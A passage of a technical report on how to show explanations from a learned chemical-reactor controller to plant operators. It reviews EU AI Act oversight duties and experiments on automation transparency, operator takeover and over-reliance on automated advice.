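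The unfamiliar-state flag should be silent. Eight detectors running every minute with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 115 false flags a day, or 40% of Emerson's upper target of 288 alarms a day for one operator. If each flag made a sound, the flags would crowd out warnings about pumps and pressures. Engineers can use the current alarm guides to decide when a persistent flag should become an audible alarm. These are IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) and the fourth edition of EEMUA 191 (release reported in Operations Engineer, *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems*, 2024).

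The predicted temperature goes on the unit display because it shows the operator how much time is left. Both it and the forecast for a tripped controller can extend the existing trend chart, so neither takes up much new space. The active limits can be marked on existing gauges.

A what-if simulation takes longer because the operator has to choose a feed rate, wait for the result and compare two curves. This is practical on a normal shift but not during an alarm flood. The controller's objectives and training range change only when engineers retrain it, so they don't need permanent space either. The link to all of these should be on the reactor's own display. A plant's display network can contain hundreds or even thousands of pages, according to NRC's *Advanced Information Systems Design*, and an operator in a hurry won't search through them.

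Attribution charts and surrogate rules are for the engineer who investigates later. Even with a correct chart and the right baseline, an operator can't tell what feed to set. A controller simple enough to read directly is an exception. The reactor's rule has only two cases, so a plant that actually used it could put the rule one click away.

### When should an explanation appear?

Hiding explanations keeps screens uncluttered, but an operator may then miss one they need. Designers in other industries are under pressure to show more. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* lists interfaces that reveal a system's intent among the lessons from shipping, offshore energy and space operations.

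One solution is to show the explanation on request. At Ramey's site, lines on the screen connect measurements to the valves they control, and operators can switch these lines on or off. Ramey reports that in a process with several linked tanks, the lines helped operators see which tank was closest to overflowing, and that overflows fell by more than half. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one site and has no comparison group. Showing explanations on request also depends on operators thinking to ask. If the reactor's policy does not respond to warm water at night, operators see no unusual move that would prompt them to ask for an explanation.

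The display could instead open an explanation whenever the controller makes an unusual move, but "unusual" is hard to define. A controller that acts every minute makes 1,440 moves a day, so flagging the strangest 1% would produce about 14 notices even on a day when nothing was wrong. A rule based on consequences would be better, such as flagging any feed cut of at least 0.3 t/h made while every reading is normal. The reactor's cut of 0.5 t/h would qualify. Even then, a small mark beside the feed is safer than a window that opens over the trend.

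Researchers for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission examined a similar problem in adaptive automation, which takes on more or less of the work as conditions change. They judged existing guidance sufficient for monitoring such systems and detecting their failures, but not for choosing the conditions that trigger a change. A plant that wants explanations to appear automatically would have to test its own triggers.

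Handover is the best time to show an explanation automatically, because the operator needs it and the trigger is unambiguous. When the reactor's controller trips after its move, the unit display could show "Valve 100%. Keep feed at 9.5 t/h. At 10 t/h: 152 °C." The operator can read that in a few seconds. It should always appear in the same reserved area, following the NRC's advice on consistent screen layouts. Operators should practise with it before they need it. At a shift change, they have time for a longer list that includes any clamped limits and unexplained moves.

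### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets transparency and oversight duties for a plant controller only if it counts as high-risk. There are two ways this can happen:

- Annex III covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- Article 6(1) covers safety components of products under listed EU laws, including those on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, if the product needs a third-party assessment.

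A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A learned controller that prevents dangerous pressures in a gas network would probably qualify. The example reactor makes chemicals, so it falls outside the Annex III list. If separate interlocks protect the vessel, the reactor's controller probably falls outside Article 6(1) too, although the definition's wording on failure makes this arguable. Plant managers should settle the question with their lawyers before designing the screens.

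The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems covered through product law.

Article 13 will then require suppliers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's limitations and, where applicable, how to explain its output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. Article 26 requires the plant to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

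None of these articles requires a specific type of explanation, such as an attribution chart. The mode, the unfamiliar-state flag, the predicted path and a clear way to take control would cover much of what Article 14 requires on the screen. Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but it excludes critical infrastructure.

Article 14 also calls for a stop button, or a similar procedure, that halts the system in a safe state. For a plant controller, the button has to start a fallback controller or pass control to an operator whose screen already shows the required feed cut, because stopping the software isn't enough. If someone stops the reactor's controller just before its move, the operator has only seven minutes to act.

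## Do explanation displays improve takeovers, or mainly confidence?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an explanation display helps trained operators take over from a learned plant controller. The nearest studies used conventional automation, AI advisers or military decision aids. Their displays often improved performance, so the claim that explanations mainly make people confident is too strong. But the displays helped people accept good advice more than they helped them reject bad advice, and operators need to recognize when the controller is wrong to know when to take over.

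### What a decisive experiment would need

A study of this question should use trained operators and a simulated plant run by a learned controller. The controller has to fail at an operating point outside its training, so that the operators must take over in a situation they haven't rehearsed. The researchers need to measure performance, understanding and trust separately.

The example reactor could provide the scenario. Its controller was trained on forecasts of up to 5 °C of warming. When the warming reaches 8 °C, the controller opens the cooling valve fully, leaves the feed at 10 t/h and then trips. The operator has about 11 minutes to cut the feed to 9.5 t/h before the temperature passes 150 °C, and trying to add cooling will not help.

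If researchers compared an explanation display only with an ordinary screen, any benefit might come from the extra plant data rather than the explanation. They could separate the two effects by testing four groups of operators.

| Group | Display | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Trend chart with limits and valve position | A good ordinary screen |
| Forecast | The same, plus the predicted temperature | The value of a prediction |
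| Reason | The same, plus a tested reason for the last move and the training range | The value of an explanation |
| False reason | The forecast display, plus a plausible but wrong reason | Whether the explanation has to be true |

The researchers could measure performance by the operators' first feed change and the peak temperature. To measure understanding, they could pause the simulator before the trip and ask the operators what feed the controller would set for a forecast of 8 °C. They could also ask how ready the operators feel to take over, then compare the answers with what the operators do.

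An experiment on trust needs both right and wrong moves by the controller, because leaving it on is warranted only when its move is right. If a display makes operators leave the controller on more often in both cases, it has made them more willing to accept the controller's moves without helping them tell right moves from wrong ones.

The experiment needs many operators because each can provide only one unexpected takeover. After experiencing one trip, they will expect another. Suppose 60% of operators make the right first move with the forecast display and 80% do when the reason is added. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 80 operators in each of the two groups, so several plants would probably have to take part.

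The simulator is less of an obstacle. The testbed that Ranjan and Kaisare built for studying operators and MPC already includes faults and disturbances, logs every keystroke and mouse movement, and can work with eye trackers. Someone would have to replace its MPC with a learned controller.

None of the studies below meets all these conditions. The most realistic ones tested licensed operators, but with conventional automation. The chemical-plant study that came closest used reinforcement learning to advise people rather than to control the plant.

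### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. They call an automatic system transparent when operators can directly see its responsibilities, goals, activities and effects.

Two of the experiments concerned automation of individual components, such as interlocks, controllers and protection functions. The transparent displays showed automatic activity beside the component it affected and added detailed pages for controllers and programs. The system also reported its activity aloud and on screen. According to a systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, operators with the transparent displays responded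 faster to minor and major upsets, detected more process deviations and were better at completing tasks such as a start-up sequence. They also rated the work as less complex.

One comparison nearly isolates the effect of giving operators a reason. Operators rated their own situation awareness higher when spoken messages reported both an equipment failure and its cause, but not when the messages reported only the failure. However, van de Merwe and colleagues point out that this rating scale may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

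In the remaining experiment, an automatic system carried out the procedures for a cold start-up of the whole plant, and operators intervened when it was interrupted. Separate displays showed which step the system was executing, its alerts, its past activity and the actions still to come. Operators without these displays had to infer all this from the plant's readings. The displays made no difference to goal achievement, workload, awareness or self-rated performance, but operators who had them detected fewer process deviations and checked system information less often.

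This is the more worrying result for learned controllers, which also tend to coordinate several parts of a plant. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for Idaho National Laboratory, cites an experiment from this series, apparently this one, as evidence that such displays can overload operators and distract them from core tasks. The operators didn't report a higher workload, so distraction seems more likely than overload. They may also have relied on the new displays and stopped checking the plant for themselves.

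The experiments can't show whether the type of automation or the type of display explains the difference in results. The successful displays put information beside the component, while the unsuccessful ones were separate panels. Nobody tested the start-up system with its actions drawn on the plant displays, which would be the most useful comparison for a learned controller. For the reactor, an operator reading a panel showing "valve 100%, feed 9.5 t/h" might miss a thermometer that has started to drift.

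Hiding automation can be far worse. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing left the software out of the crew's manual and transition training, and the cockpit didn't show when it was active. Faulty sensors triggered it in two fatal accidents, and the pilots struggled against a system they couldn't identify. These accidents are strong evidence for showing operators that a controller is active and what it is doing to the valves, but much weaker evidence for explaining its reasoning in detail.

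### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

Operators who check less are safe only if the automation is right. The clearest test is *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, a more transparent display showed how the program scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it included. When the program left out a condition, that condition's symbol was missing from the display, so an attentive student could see the mistake.

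The table gives partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in a score is associated with the change of display. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

| Measure | Change with the transparent display | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | More often | 0.34 |
| Wrong advice rejected | No reliable change | Not reported |
| Tendency to agree with the program | Stronger | 0.18 |
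| Time to reach a correct decision | Shorter | 0.09 |
| Perceived workload | Lower | 0.07 |
| Trust rating | Higher | 0.05 |

The students' overall ability to tell good advice from bad also improved, with a partial eta squared of 0.16. This seems to contradict the second row, but the explanation lies in how psychologists calculate that ability. If H is the share of correct advice people accept and F the share of wrong advice they accept, then

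sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), and bias c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2,

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A more negative c means a stronger tendency to agree.

Suppose operators leave the reactor's controller on for 80% of its correct moves and 50% of its wrong ones. With an explanation, the first figure rises to 92% and the second stays the same. Sensitivity rises from 0.84 to 1.41 and bias moves from −0.42 to −0.70, although the operators catch no more mistakes. A study that reported only sensitivity, or only the total number of correct decisions, would make the display look better at exposing errors than it is.

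Higher acceptance still has practical value. Suppose the controller makes 100 moves that look odd, and 99 of them are right. The explanation would prevent about 12 needless interventions, such as an operator restoring the reactor's feed after a correct cut. But operators would still have only a 50% chance of stopping the one wrong move.

Other studies with the same kind of task have given mixed results on wrong advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, more transparency helped people reject wrong advice when the adviser was less reliable but not when it was more reliable, probably because people examine a reliable adviser's reasoning less closely. This is discouraging for plants, because operators have even less reason to check a controller as reliable as the one at Yokkaichi. A 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues found that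 transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* that transparency didn't make decisions more accurate, but people checked the advice less often. They counted this as a benefit because it saved effort without reducing accuracy. In a plant, less checking could also be a warning, since the nuclear operators who checked less also detected fewer deviations.

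### Flags, time pressure and explanations on request

Researchers have tried several ways to make people more selective about advice, including showing them how confident the program is. In the study with 131 students, about half also saw whether the program was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). When it was only somewhat confident, these students rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, so the label did not improve overall accuracy.

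Confidence information worked better in an earlier study of pilots dealing with aircraft icing. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so pilots were usually right to distrust it. The reactor's unfamiliar-state flag would help in the same way only if the controller's moves were usually wrong when the flag appeared. If most flags are false alarms, operators who learn to distrust flagged moves will mostly interrupt a controller that is working correctly.

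Time pressure also limits how much an explanation can help. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to judge each recommendation. Transparency improved accuracy, but it didn't offset the harm from the shorter deadline. An operator usually has minutes, but during an alarm flood perhaps only one minute for the reactor.

*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) again found that transparency improved accuracy and speed, but feedback meant to calibrate trust added no further benefit. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that letting people choose how much information to see made them no more accurate than giving them a fixed amount. Plants may still want to show explanations on request to save screen space, but they shouldn't expect operators to choose the right moment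 to look.

All these tasks involved separate decisions, each with a recommended answer. But a plant keeps changing while the operator decides, and a learned controller usually acts without waiting for approval. The results are therefore more relevant to whether an operator overrides a controller than to how well the operator runs the plant afterwards.

### Why the reviews disagree

Van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 papers published up to January 2021 and found 17 suitable experiments. They concluded that transparency showed promise for improving awareness and performance without adding to workload when people supervised an automatic system or judged its proposals. But 12 of the experiments used people who weren't experts in the task, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 participants. Only Skraaning and Jamieson's experiment was set in a process plant.

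Meta-analyses also reach different conclusions. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites one by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, among the reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. She also gave 24 people a machine-learning aid for planning maintenance and found no evidence that showing the aid's rationale improved their performance or the way they relied on it, although an experiment this small could easily miss a modest benefit.

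The word "transparency" covers very different displays, which probably accounts for much of the disagreement. The most common design framework in this research, the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, has three levels. The first shows an automatic system's goals and actions, the second its reasoning, and the third the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed attempts to validate the model in their Idaho report. They found that task performance only sometimes improved as the model predicted, effects on trust were occasionally convincing, and effects on situation awareness were sparse and weak.

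They also found that designers had assigned the same information to different levels, even within the laboratory that created the model. Results for "level 2" in two experiments might therefore concern different displays. They judged it premature to call the model validated. Bhaskara likewise reports that the highest level of transparency didn't always produce the best outcome.

A plant can't use an average over such varied displays to decide whether to show its operators a predicted temperature or a bar chart. Findings from students also may not transfer to operators. Jamieson and Skraaning raised this objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, about a meta-analysis of how much work to automate. Only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis included participants who weren't students, and those four showed little consistent effect on performance,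 workload or awareness.

Some of the evidence from experts is more positive. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The study with 131 students lists this among several experiments with experts, which generally found better performance with transparency.

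### Army pilots and the handoff of tasks

The newest experiment with professionals also studied how control passes between a person and a machine. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 US Army pilots on four simple computer tasks done at the same time. They watched warning lights, answered radio calls, tracked a moving target and balanced fuel tanks. Software estimated their workload and could take over any task or hand it back. In the voluntary condition it suggested each handoff, and in the forced condition it made the handoff automatically.

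A transparent panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered a handoff. Without it, the pilots saw only the switches for each task. Every pilot spent ten minutes in each of the four combinations. The simulation paused at intervals while the pilots answered questions about the current readings, what they meant and what would happen next.

The report's averages don't support the conclusion in its summary. The summary states that the transparent panel increased workload, with an effect size of 0.35, and impaired multitasking and awareness, and it recommends hiding the panel during demanding flights. The table below omits the minus signs that the researchers added to some scores for their analysis, so higher efficiency is better.

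| Measure | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Questions about what would happen next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Questions about what the readings meant | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Workload rating out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Pilots with the panel multitasked more efficiently and anticipated events much better, while their workload ratings barely differed. They did worse only on the questions about meaning. Vogl and colleagues may have misread the direction of the scores they reversed, or the table may contain an error. Until they resolve the conflict, the study is poor evidence for showing or hiding such a panel.

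The result for handoffs is more consistent. Pilots answered 84% of the questions about meaning correctly after voluntary handoffs and 64% after forced ones, a very large effect of 0.63. On questions about current readings, they did slightly worse after voluntary handoffs (56%) than after forced ones (64%). Vogl and colleagues also report that voluntary handoffs improved trust, but their evidence is mainly how long pilots looked at automated tasks. Pilots' answers to a trust questionnaire hardly changed with either the panel or the type of handoff.

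None of these handoffs followed a failure, and the tasks were much simpler than running a plant. A controller that trips can't wait for the operator to agree to a handoff. But a controller approaching the edge of its training range could suggest a takeover while it was still working, which would give the reactor's operator time to check the valve and plan the feed cut.

### AI advice in simulated process plants

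*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes the study closest to the case of a learned controller in a chemical plant. In it, 47 participants handled upsets in a simulation of formaldehyde production, one group with an AI system and the other without. The system combined reinforcement learning with an influence diagram, a graph of how decisions and uncertain events affect outcomes. It detected deviations and recommended procedures and specific control values.

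People with the system performed better and reported a lower workload. The effect on their awareness is unclear because the paper's abstract reports an increase, while its introduction warns that awareness could decrease and that people could rely too much on the system. Abbas and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on abnormal procedures in nuclear plants, in which a support system cut errors and decision time by 25% each among 32 graduate students.

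Both experiments compared advice with no advice. They show that a good recommendation can help someone handle an upset, but not whether explaining it would help further. A failure that stops the controller may also stop the adviser, leaving operators without advice when they most need it.

In the formaldehyde plant study, Abbas and colleagues used records of the process and of each participant's on-screen actions to predict, with 95.8% accuracy, whether the participant would handle an upset successfully. If this holds for experienced operators, such records would be a better measure of readiness to take over than self-reported confidence, and would be useful in a decisive experiment.

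Operators also switch MPC off when they don't understand its moves. Ranjan and Kaisare note that a puzzling move can be correct, but that MPC's moves can be completely inappropriate after a failure. An explanation that persuaded operators to keep the controller on in both cases would increase its time in service, but would make the plant safer only in the first.

### Testing the claim about confidence

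In several of the experiments, explanations improved performance more than trust or self-rated understanding, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they mainly raised confidence. The students' acceptance of correct advice rose far more than their trust ratings. The nuclear crews responded faster to upsets when they could see what individual components were doing. Drivers who saw a heartbeat display of the automation's uncertainty took over more safely, and their trust matched the conditions better. In one study in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, transparency improved people's scores on awareness tests but not their ratings of their own awareness.

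There is also good evidence that people misjudge how much an explanation has helped them. In Towers and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man test, people's ratings of how well they understood an explanation didn't correlate with their accuracy. Most students who tried the Early Warning alarms found them helpful, but the students' diagnoses became no more accurate. Neither experiment gave participants a reason to take over from a controller, but both show that satisfaction surveys can't replace tests of performance.

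The most consistent problem is that explanations can lead people to agree with the automation even when it is wrong. People can perform better with an explanation because the automation is usually right and they interfere less. That trust is warranted, and in the reactor it would keep an impatient operator from overriding a correct feed cut. It becomes unwarranted when the controller meets a condition it can't handle and the operator defers to it for the same reasons as before.

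### Does understanding a controller help someone run the plant?

Even an operator who correctly understands the controller may struggle to replace it. Tikhonov and DeDeo (2023), in *Prediction, Explanation, and Control*, studied this gap with a simple chatbot that had four states, each shown as an emoji. People could send it either of two emojis to change its state. Predicting meant naming the most likely next state, explaining meant picking the input that had caused the final state, and controlling meant choosing an input that would lead to a goal.

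In one experiment, people trained in one of three skills, which were predicting, explaining and controlling a chatbot, and then took tests of the other two without feedback. Those who trained to control the chatbot could also predict and explain it. Training in prediction or explanation didn't transfer to the other skills. In another experiment, Tikhonov and DeDeo found no strong correlations between the three abilities, though the task was so hard for participants that it could have hidden a real link.

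A chatbot with four states is much simpler than a refinery, and the participants had no experience with the chatbot. Plant operators may get more from an explanation because they have already run the process by hand. If so, explanations could become less useful as automatic control removes that experience. That possibility is a reason to let operators practise the feed cut in a simulator as well as read why the controller made it.

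Tikhonov and DeDeo also found that when part of the system was hidden, people tended to consider only the most likely possibility. Suppose forecasts of warm water come true 40% of the time. An operator who plans only for the more likely outcome, no warming, would restore the reactor's feed to 10 t/h, and in four cases out of ten the temperature would rise toward 152 °C. A takeover display should therefore show the predicted temperature both with and without the warming.
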